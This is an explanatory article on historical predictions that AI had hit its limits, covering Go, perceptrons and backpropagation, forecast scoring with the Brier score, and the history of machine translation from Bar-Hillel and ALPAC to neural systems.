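# Predictions that AI had reached its limits, and what happened next

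## What it means to predict a limit

A prediction of a limit is a claim that a system, a method or machines in general will not be able to do something. People have made such predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the first electronic computers, sometimes with a date but more often without one. In July 1997, shortly after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a fan of the board game Go, who said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Nineteen years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the eighteen-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, as Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo* recounted. When the reporter who had interviewed Hut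 wrote to him again for *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army*, an April 2016 article that the Deccan Herald also ran, Hut replied, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction."

Hut had good reasons for his prediction. A chess player chooses among about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a Go player among about 200. The newspaper calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move to look as far ahead in Go as the best programs did in chess. Searching that far would still help little, because nobody had a good way to program a computer to judge a Go position. A chess program can judge a position roughly by adding up the values of the pieces, but in Go one stone can turn a losing position around. Programmers tried to write in the judgement by hand, and one of the strongest programs recognised some 1,100 patterns. Hut reckoned that a reasonably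 intelligent beginner could still beat all the programs after a few months. DeepMind's team got round the problem by having AlphaGo learn the patterns, first from millions of human moves and then from games against itself.

### The basic terms

AlphaGo learned with neural networks. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from examples. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each connection strength slightly to reduce it. The numbers adjusted in training are called the network's parameters. After many rounds, the early layers of a network for images may respond to edges and the later ones to faces, though no programmer described either. In symbolic AI, the older approach, people write the rules and symbols themselves.

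A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training raises the probability of whatever came next in the original. To write, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, works this way. Today's reasoning models do too, but developers also train them to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

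Scaling means making a model better by using more parameters, data and computing power with much the same design. Prediction error falls so regularly as these three grow that, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers can estimate how much doubling the data will reduce the error before they pay for the training run. These regularities, called scaling laws, predict average error on text the model has not seen, but not the size at which a model will start to do long division. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than a hundred experts, notes that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from extra computing power at the time of use. The claim that bigger models have stopped helping is therefore separate from the claim that progress has stopped, and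 could be true even if progress continues.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark score depends partly on elicitation, the choice of prompt, tools and settings used to get a model to show an ability, and poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Benchmark scores can also overstate ability, since systems often do better on benchmarks than in real work. The *International AI Safety Report* calls current abilities "jagged" because the same system can excel on a hard benchmark and fail at something basic.

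### A system, a method, all machines

People often confuse three different claims about AI's limits. The system claim is that a given system fails at a task, the method claim is that a given method will never do it, and the machine claim is that no machine ever will.

A hypothetical example shows how much the system, method and machine claims differ. A researcher asks a small language model to add 200 pairs of six-digit numbers, and it gets nine right. The questions are fair, the marking is correct, and a second laboratory gets the same result, so the system claim is about as well supported as claims in this field get. A year later, another group trains a model of the same design with fifty times as many parameters, and it gets 194 right, so the method claim is false. The machine claim was already false before the first test, because pocket calculators can add six-digit numbers.

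The original experiment was sound, but it tested only one model, so it could not show how performance changes with size. If the researcher had tested five sizes and found no improvement from the smallest to the largest, the method claim would have had real support, though a sixth size might still have contradicted it. The system claim also needs a qualification, because the same small model might have answered sixty sums correctly if the prompt had told it to work column by column.

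Two of the three claims in the 1997 article on Go held up. Existing programs did lose to people with a few months' practice. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go", and that claim also held up well, since AlphaGo searched ahead but relied on neural networks to guide the search. The third claim, that a winning machine was a century away, was wrong. It rested on the failure of brute-force search, and one method's failure is weak evidence about methods nobody has tried yet.

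Specialists make the same mistake in published papers. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects examples from research on language processing. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple algorithm could alter a reading test in ways that fooled the programs of the day but not people. The best program they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version, yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also compares two language models of nearly identical design. BERT, from 2018, did slightly worse than chance on a test of commonsense reasoning, but within about two years its successor DeBERTa got 96 percent, which showed that BERT's failure was not a limit of the method.

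In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that just over half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. The median paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time of testing, by 10.45 points on an index of general capability. That figure is uncertain because most papers do not say when the testing took place, so the auditors had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers with a stated date, the gap is 3.52 points. The auditors also did not rerun any tests, so some of the reported failures may well persist in newer models, but neither limitation affects the estimate about abstracts.

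Some statements only look like predictions of a limit. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained purely on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" is the relation between language and a world outside it, but points out that it then implies nothing about how well such a system will translate or answer questions. The quality of a system's translations is therefore not evidence for or against the argument. Later papers nevertheless cited it as if it predicted performance on such tasks.

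### Turing's reply to "never"

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream, and do something really new. He observed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in his life, each of them ugly, designed for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and he concludes that all machines must be like that.

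The sample is misleading because nearly all those machines had very little storage. Until shortly before Turing wrote, room for even a thousand digits was rare. He argued that the complaint that machines showed little variety of behaviour was just another way of saying that they had little storage. He compared generalizing from such machines to the reasoning of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

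Turing's reply removes a bad reason for believing that machines will never do something, but it doesn't supply a reason to believe that they will. Turing acknowledged that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", though according to *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he slightly understated his case. His reply also applies to optimists who extend a scaling law beyond the largest model yet built, because they too are generalising from known machines. How far either generalisation can be trusted depends on whether the sample varied the thing that makes the difference. Storage hardly varied among the machines that most people had seen by 1950, and the researcher with one small language model has not varied size at all.

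Turing accepted that some limits are provable. Mathematical logic shows that for any given digital computer, there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. He replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits. A proof is a far better reason to say "never" than a lifetime of seeing poor machines, provided that the proof covers the machines people build later.

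### What makes a prediction scorable

Turing also made his own forecast about a game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Few forecasts of the period were as exact, yet people still dispute whether it was wrong. Most commentators think it was, because no program could do this in 2000. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that "about fifty years" is not exactly fifty. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that Turing referred to the end of the century immediately afterward.

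To score a prediction without that kind of argument, a judge needs a task, a class of systems, a date and a probability. Turing specified the task and the systems, but was a little vague about the date. He gave no probability (the 70 percent describes the interrogator's chances, not his own confidence). Hut's "may be a hundred years" is vaguer still, and he could have cited the "may" to avoid admitting he was wrong. The date is especially important because without one, a prediction that AI will never do a task can be proved wrong but not right, while a prediction that it will do the task some day can be proved right but not wrong.

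Given all four elements, the usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts. Suppose that in 1997 one person had put the chance of a program beating a top Go professional within twenty years at 5 percent, and another had put it at 40 percent. The event happened, so the first person scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the second scores 0.36. If no program had won, the scores would have been 0.0025 and 0.16. A forecast of "never" means p = 0, which scores 0, the best possible, if the event doesn't happen by the deadline, and 1, the worst possible, if it does.

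The squaring has a purpose. If an event really has probability q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the rest is smallest when p = q, so stating more or less confidence than one has worsens the score on average. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the measure for the United States Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate what they thought. His version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern figure. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while someone who had said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42.

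That monotonous forecaster would still have had perfect calibration, which means that predicted events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Events that a well-calibrated person gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Brier saw that calibration alone is easy to achieve and not enough, because a forecast is most useful when it is close to 0 or 1 and right. Calibration is also a property of many forecasts together, so even a large miss cannot show by itself that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since events with a 5 percent chance should sometimes happen.

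### Why famous errors are a poor sample

Memory makes old forecasts hard to judge. In the classic experiment, *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), people estimated the likelihood of various outcomes before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and tried to recall their estimates afterwards. Those who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later remembered having thought it likely, as Bernstein et al. (2016) recount. After three to six months, 84 percent of the participants showed this bias for events they believed had happened, according to a book from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Hindsight does not always make an outcome seem more foreseeable, however. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own forecasts also shifted toward the outcome, but they rated the outcome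 as less foreseeable after the event than before it.

Recollections of predictions about AI are therefore weak evidence, including those of people who say they saw it all coming. What someone wrote at the time is much better. Even then, a reader who knows that AlphaGo won has to make an effort to appreciate how persuasive the figure of a year and a half per move was.

Selection is the worse problem. Suppose a thousand people had published dated predictions of a limit. An anthology of the fifty most quotable errors would contain fifty errors whether nine hundred of those predictions had proved right or only one hundred had. Such a collection can show how intelligent people come to be mistaken, but not how often they are. Measuring that requires a study that fixes its questions in advance and scores every answer.

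The 1997 Go article is another example. A foundation in Taiwan was offering $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion. The offer was due to expire in 2000, and the reporter wrote that winning it might be "an impossible dream". No program came close in time. This pessimistic prediction specified a task, a class of systems and a date, and it was correct, but it is unlikely to appear in a list of famous forecasts.

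## Perceptrons: a correct proof and a wrong conclusion

Hut's forecast about Go had no effect on how fast Go programs improved, but the pessimism about neural networks that spread in the 1960s influenced what researchers worked on and what agencies funded. That makes it harder to judge, because it may have been self-fulfilling for a while. It began as a dispute about one machine, the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. The sociologist Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reconstructed the dispute from papers of the time and interviews with many of the people involved.

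### Rosenblatt's machine

A perceptron sorts pictures into categories. In the Mark 1, the version that Rosenblatt's team built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, a picture fell on a grid of 400 points. The grid was connected to 512 "association units", each of which took signals from at most 40 of the points through fixed connections. The association units passed signals to output units through adjustable connections. An output unit multiplied each signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, added the results, and switched on if the total was above a threshold.

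Training changed only this last set of weights. After each wrong answer, it shifted them in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. Rosenblatt claimed that this would always succeed after a finite number of corrections if some setting of the weights could do the task. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had known Rosenblatt since high school, did not believe it at first, but the theorem was correct.

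The US Office of Naval Research paid for Rosenblatt's work and presented it to the press in Washington in July 1958. The Mark 1 did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer. After 30 or 40 examples, the simulation could correctly tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field in 97 out of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the newspaper, Rosenblatt said that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant translation of speech was one more step away, though a difficult one.

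The demonstration supported very little of this. A perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the grid. Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles if they had been of similar size and in random positions. Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", although he had written in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". He was much more candid in his technical work. His 1962 book lists fifteen open problems, including how to train more than one layer of connections and how to separate a figure from its background.

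### What a single threshold unit cannot compute

The simplest task that defeats a lone output unit is exclusive-or, the rule "one or the other but not both". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that a unit multiplies the first input by a weight a and the second by a weight b, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold t. It has to get four cases right:

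- For inputs 0 and 0 the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so t ≥ 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0 the output must be 1, so a > t.
- For inputs 0 and 1 the output must be 1, so b > t.
- For inputs 1 and 1 the output must be 0, so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights and threshold satisfy all four conditions, so no training procedure can find them, and Rosenblatt's theorem does not apply.

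The same fact can be shown geometrically, with the four pairs of inputs as the corners of a square. A threshold unit outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. Exclusive-or requires separating one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, which no straight line can do.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 on each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, with a weight of 1 on each input and −2 on the hidden unit's signal.

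| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

These weights work because a person who knew the answer chose them. Researchers knew early on that the hard part was getting a machine to find them from examples. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. He wrote that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had discovered a general way to train the intermediate layers.

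### What the 1969 book proved, and what it guessed

Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert began studying the limits of these machines in 1963. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed machines with one layer of adjustable weights. They also restricted the association units, because a unit that could compute any function of the whole picture could compute the answer by itself. In the two main cases, each unit takes signals either from a limited number of points or from points inside a small circle.

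Such a machine can compute exclusive-or, since one association unit can take in both inputs. Exclusive-or is the two-point case of parity, which asks whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. Parity becomes harder as the picture grows. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute it only if at least one association unit receives signals from every point on the grid, however large the grid. For the Mark 1, that would have meant a unit with 400 connections instead of 40.

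They proved something similar about connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all in one piece. For units limited to small circles, the proof uses four long figures that are identical in the middle and differ only at their ends. The first figure is in separate pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves the figure in separate pieces again. No association unit's circle reaches both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the total at the output unit, whatever happens at the other end. To class the second and third figures correctly, each change alone must lift the total over the threshold, so both amounts must be positive. Together they lift the total higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classes the fourth figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

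An ordinary computer program can check parity or connectedness with simple step-by-step methods, and Minsky and Papert emphasized this contrast with the perceptron. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. That is a fair answer if the aim is to imitate human perception, but it does not help an engineer who needs the task done. Block's more damaging complaint was that Minsky and Papert had taken the single-layer machine for the final structure, when Rosenblatt's group had treated it as "a temporary handhold".

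*Perceptrons* offered an opinion on networks with more trained layers. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason to suppose the perceptron's virtues would carry over to a many-layered version. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that someone might still discover a powerful convergence theorem. Later summaries often present this judgement as a mathematical result, though Minsky and Papert had labelled it as a guess.

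The guess had some experience behind it. By Minsky and Papert's account, perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, performance had fallen off very quickly as the tasks got harder, and bigger machines had usually not helped much. But hardly any of these experiments used well-trained networks with several layers, because nobody yet had the reliable training method that later made the difference.

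"Sterile" is also too vague to score, and the judgement came with no date or probability. It looks fairly good as a forecast for the 1970s, but the more the book itself discouraged people from trying, the less credit the forecast deserves.

### Whether the book killed the field

According to the popular story, *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks almost by itself. Minsky encouraged this idea, telling Jeremy Bernstein of The New Yorker in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

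The dates that Olazaran collected do not fit this account very well. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford spent the early 1960s looking for a way to train multilayer networks. Widrow remembered it roughly as "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." By about 1966 he had moved on to adaptive antennas, where the single-layer training rule he had devised with Marcian Hoff worked very well. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same problem with multilayer networks, and its money was running out. It switched to symbolic AI in about 1965 or 1966, hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it to program in LISP, and built a mobile robot called Shakey. Two of the three main American groups had therefore left the field about three years before the book came out.

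Rosenblatt continued his research, but without the money he wanted. The Office of Naval Research gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or millions, but it had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. A Cornell colleague also blamed the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget, which required military research to have a direct military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

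More money might not have changed much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt's work from the naval office, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. Digital computers were improving quickly, but the centres for symbolic AI had most of the access, and many people thought simulating a parallel network was a poor use of a machine that does one thing at a time.

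The book still deserves some of the blame. Minsky had been making its main arguments in print and at conferences since around 1960, so they could influence people long before it was published in 1969. Rosen recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". After publication, many readers took the theorems about single-layer machines to apply to neural networks in general, and no group still had the standing to correct them. In a later article, Olazaran attributes this "official" reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which gained legitimacy from having no serious rival. In the 1970s, Paul Werbos worked out an equivalent of the later training method and suggested using it on multilayer networks, but almost nobody took it up. This is the best evidence that the pessimism did harm, since the method researchers needed already existed.

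The interviews warrant some caution because Olazaran conducted many of them in 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again and everyone knew how the story had turned out. But the claim that the training problem came first does not depend on them. Hawkins's 1961 review, Rosenblatt's 1962 book and a 1965 textbook by Nils Nilsson, one of Rosen's colleagues, all describe the problem plainly.

### Backpropagation

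In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, the method that revived the field. Training a hidden unit requires knowing how much it contributed to the network's error, but the examples specify only what the output units should do. Rosenblatt had already suggested sending the error backwards from the outputs in 1962, and had used the term "back-propagating", but he had no mathematical theory of how to do it.

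What stood in the way was the threshold. With an all-or-nothing unit, a slight change in a weight usually leaves the output exactly as it was, so there is no way to tell whether the change was a step in the right direction. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve:

o = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs and o is its output. The slope of this curve is o(1 − o), which makes the error signals easy to calculate. For an output unit with target value T, the error signal is

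d = o(1 − o)(T − o)

A hidden unit's error signal is its slope, o(1 − o), times the sum of the output units' error signals, each multiplied by the weight connecting that output unit to the hidden unit. Each weight then changes by a small constant times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the signal that passed through it.

Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when the target is 1. Its error signal is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. A hidden unit with output 0.5, connected to the output unit by a weight of 2, gets an error signal of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.096 = 0.048. Both signals are positive, so the weights on active connections into both units go up, and next time the output will be a little closer to 1. With more layers, the same calculation continues backwards one layer at a time.

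A small network of this kind learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations of the four input pairs. Another, with four inputs, four hidden units and one output, learned parity after 45,200 presentations. More impressively, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's network NETtalk learned to pronounce English text. It reached 95 percent accuracy on its 1,024 training words and 78 percent on a further passage from the same speaker.

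Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines had been "misplaced". They did not have the convergence theorem that the 1969 passage had mentioned. Backpropagation reduces the error step by step, and it can get stuck before reaching the lowest possible error. They argued that this hardly ever mattered in practice.

### The defence of 1988

Minsky and Papert conceded little in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons* they published in 1988. In the new epilogue, which Olazaran quotes at length, they described backpropagation as just one way of computing a slope. They wrote that the field's early researchers had all known that such hill-climbing methods work on easy problems but almost always become impractical on large ones, and they saw no proof that the new networks were any different. One network had taken 45,200 trials to learn the parity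 of four inputs, and they wrote that nobody could tell whether that was a good result or a bad one without a theory of why it took so many.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, gave a more personal defence. He admitted "some hostility" behind the research, and said he and Minsky had thought money and effort were being wasted on misleading applications. But he said they also wanted to find out what networks were good for, and that over half the book reported findings in networks' favour. In his account, the research culture favoured a single mechanism for all intelligence, so readers took the book as proof that networks were bad at everything.

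The 1969 text partly supports him. It shows, for instance, that a perceptron can easily recognise whether a figure is convex, because checking points three at a time is enough, and its introduction denies any opposition to machines that learn. But the same introduction dismisses most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value", and the regretful tone of 1988 is hard to reconcile with what Minsky told The New Yorker in 1981.

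Papert did not believe that faster machines explained the revival of neural networks, since the celebrated demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he was right, weak hardware does not explain why backpropagation arrived so late. He also argued that such small demonstrations gave no reason to expect the method to work at a realistic size, and he thought that networks scaled very badly.

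In 1988 nobody had the evidence to settle whether large neural networks would do well on large problems when small ones had done little on small problems. DARPA, formerly ARPA, was starting a research programme on neural networks, and Fields, its deputy director of research, said it was based on the belief that they would. He conceded that the theory was not good enough to support this belief and called the programme a gamble. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, after a proposal for $390 million over eight years.

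### From the second slump to ImageNet

For about two decades the sceptics seemed to be right. Mitchell (2021) writes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked well on fairly simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems. Symbolic AI had also failed to keep its promises, and when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990 she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Many researchers turned to statistical methods. In a note on his *Foreword* to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) recalls that neural network research "died again". The slump was never total, however. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a multilayer network with backpropagation to do the real but narrow task of reading handwritten postcodes.

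Most people changed their minds after the 2012 round of an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a multilayer network that got 15.3 percent of the pictures wrong. The next best entry, which did not use a deep neural network, got 26.2 percent wrong.

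Their network was the same type as LeCun's postcode reader, and they trained it with the method that Hinton had helped to publish 26 years earlier. Its size was new, with about 650,000 units and some 60 million parameters, compared with nine units in the parity network of 1986. They trained it on 1.2 million pictures in less than a week, using two graphics processors. Mitchell credits the wider revival to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and improvements in training, and the 2012 network used all of them. The scaling objection of 1988 was accurate for the networks of its time, but it failed once data and computing power had grown by several orders of magnitude.

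Minsky and Papert had also asked for a theory of which tasks a given kind of network can learn and with what resources, and the contest did not provide one. Bottou would rather know what they understood that the research of the 1960s and the 1980s lacked than whether their book killed perceptron research, which he thinks is the wrong question. He suspects that deep learning lacks it too. Like Rumelhart and his colleagues in 1986, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had no guarantee that training would find the best weights for their network.

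## Machine translation: a barrier that stood for half a century

The best-known case against machine translation came from a founder of the field, unlike Minsky and Papert's criticism of the perceptron groups, which came from outside. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, began working on machine translation at MIT in 1951, when he was probably the only person in the world who spent most of his time on it. He organised its first conference a year later. By the end of 1958, the field occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers and cost about $3 million a year. Some groups believed that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel visited almost all the major American centres that autumn and concluded that they were pursuing the wrong goal.

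The goal was fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning output as good as an experienced translator's, without human correction. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called this goal unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". He gave his argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

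### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out what "pen" means in "The box was in the pen," when the sentence describes where a boy found his lost toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and most other languages have a separate word for each, so a translator has to choose. Any competent reader of English chooses the enclosure without noticing.

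Grammar can't show which sense of "pen" is meant, because both are nouns. Nearby words aren't enough either. A program that learned to choose the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is close by would be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen". The reader relies on knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Macklovitch (1995) pointed out that the reader also has to reason about what can fit inside what.

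Bar-Hillel aimed the example at an idea from Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel agreed, but only for intelligent readers, who also use what they already know. He argued that a machine would lack that knowledge even with a whole book in its memory.

His colleagues usually replied that somebody should give the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work these facts out when they need them. Bar-Hillel could imagine a machine doing the same, but he knew of no serious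 proposal for one that would do it in the right circumstances.

This last step is the weak one. The pen example shows that translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world, but Bar-Hillel's claim that machines could never have such knowledge rested mainly on the fact that nobody in 1960 had proposed a way to give it to them. His standard is also a problem. He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain any. He thought that even occasional cases would force a human editor to check everything. Yet he also said that he was comparing machines with the average qualified translator, who makes mistakes too, so a machine could occasionally misread a word like "pen" and still meet that standard.

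### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had been funding machine translation research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. About half of the main text of ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is about human translators, and the committee found that there were more translators than the work required. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

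The committee then printed four systems' translations of passages from a Russian article on space biology. In one, the guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". In another, the cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for cell and cage and another for tissue and fabric. These errors came from the same kind of ambiguity as Bar-Hillel's "pen" example, but in ordinary scientific prose. A third system often avoided choosing by printing several options, such as "onion/bow".

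In a separate test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers worked 21 percent more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The Air Force paid people to correct its machine's output, which brought the cost to $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Its staff translators cost about $40, but outside contractors charged $33. The Air Force system took an average of 109 days to process a document.

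ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended practical help for human translators, such as better reference works, and support for the study of language with computers as a science, for which Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. Its prediction was much more careful than Bar-Hillel's, and it held up better. The members wrote that nobody could guarantee machine translation would not arrive suddenly, though they thought this very unlikely, and they quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced it would be feasible some day.

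Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and persuaded the public that machine translation was hopeless. But as with *Perceptrons*, the decline had started before publication. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the agencies had been losing faith and cutting budgets for four or five years. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown University's received no funding after 1963. A few others continued, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975.

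Hutchins thinks the committee was right that the translations were poor but unfair in places. It compared systems working on unprepared text, two of them still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration built to handle a few chosen sentences. It also considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian. Some users were happier with the translations than the committee was. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used them unedited because they came quickly.

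The optimists' forecasts were no better. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson that "freely usable machine translation" would be available within four to five years. Four years later, Josselson (1971) wrote that people in the field generally accepted Bar-Hillel's view that the full goal was exceedingly difficult, if not impossible.

### Learning from translated text

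Around 1990 a group at IBM tried to do without hand-written rules. It used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate probabilities from them. To translate a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term is the probability of e as a piece of English, and the second is the probability of f as a translation of e. The program needed no definitions of words. Bar-Hillel had warned against this kind of method in 1960, writing that a machine should never make decisions "on purely frequential reasons".

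Later statistical systems matched short phrases instead of single words, and Google used one for the free translation service it launched in 2006. These systems were far more useful than anything ALPAC had seen. But they translated one sentence at a time and mostly considered a few neighbouring words, so a toy box mentioned two sentences earlier could not affect the translation of "pen".

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers and another to write the translation from those numbers. On English-to-French news, the system scored 34.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio soon added a mechanism called attention, which lets the network weigh all the words of the original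 again for each word it writes. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. In a test on simple sentences without context, human raters found about 60 percent fewer errors on average than in the phrase-based version.

Even these gains left Bar-Hillel's problem largely unsolved. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of 1,200 ambiguous sentences, each with one translation that makes sense and one that does not. Guessing would get half of them right. Sixty years after Bar-Hillel's argument, neural translation systems that millions of people used every day got at most 60.1 percent.

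Machine translation seems to have needed much more text. A translation system learns from sentences that somebody has already translated, which are scarce compared with everything else people write. Liu, Wang and colleagues confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that translation systems benefit from knowledge gained in earlier training on general text. Large language models train on even more general text, and they can also process a whole document at once. By 2024 they were among the strongest entries for most language pairs in the field's main annual contest. They still do much worse in languages with little written material, such as Maasai.

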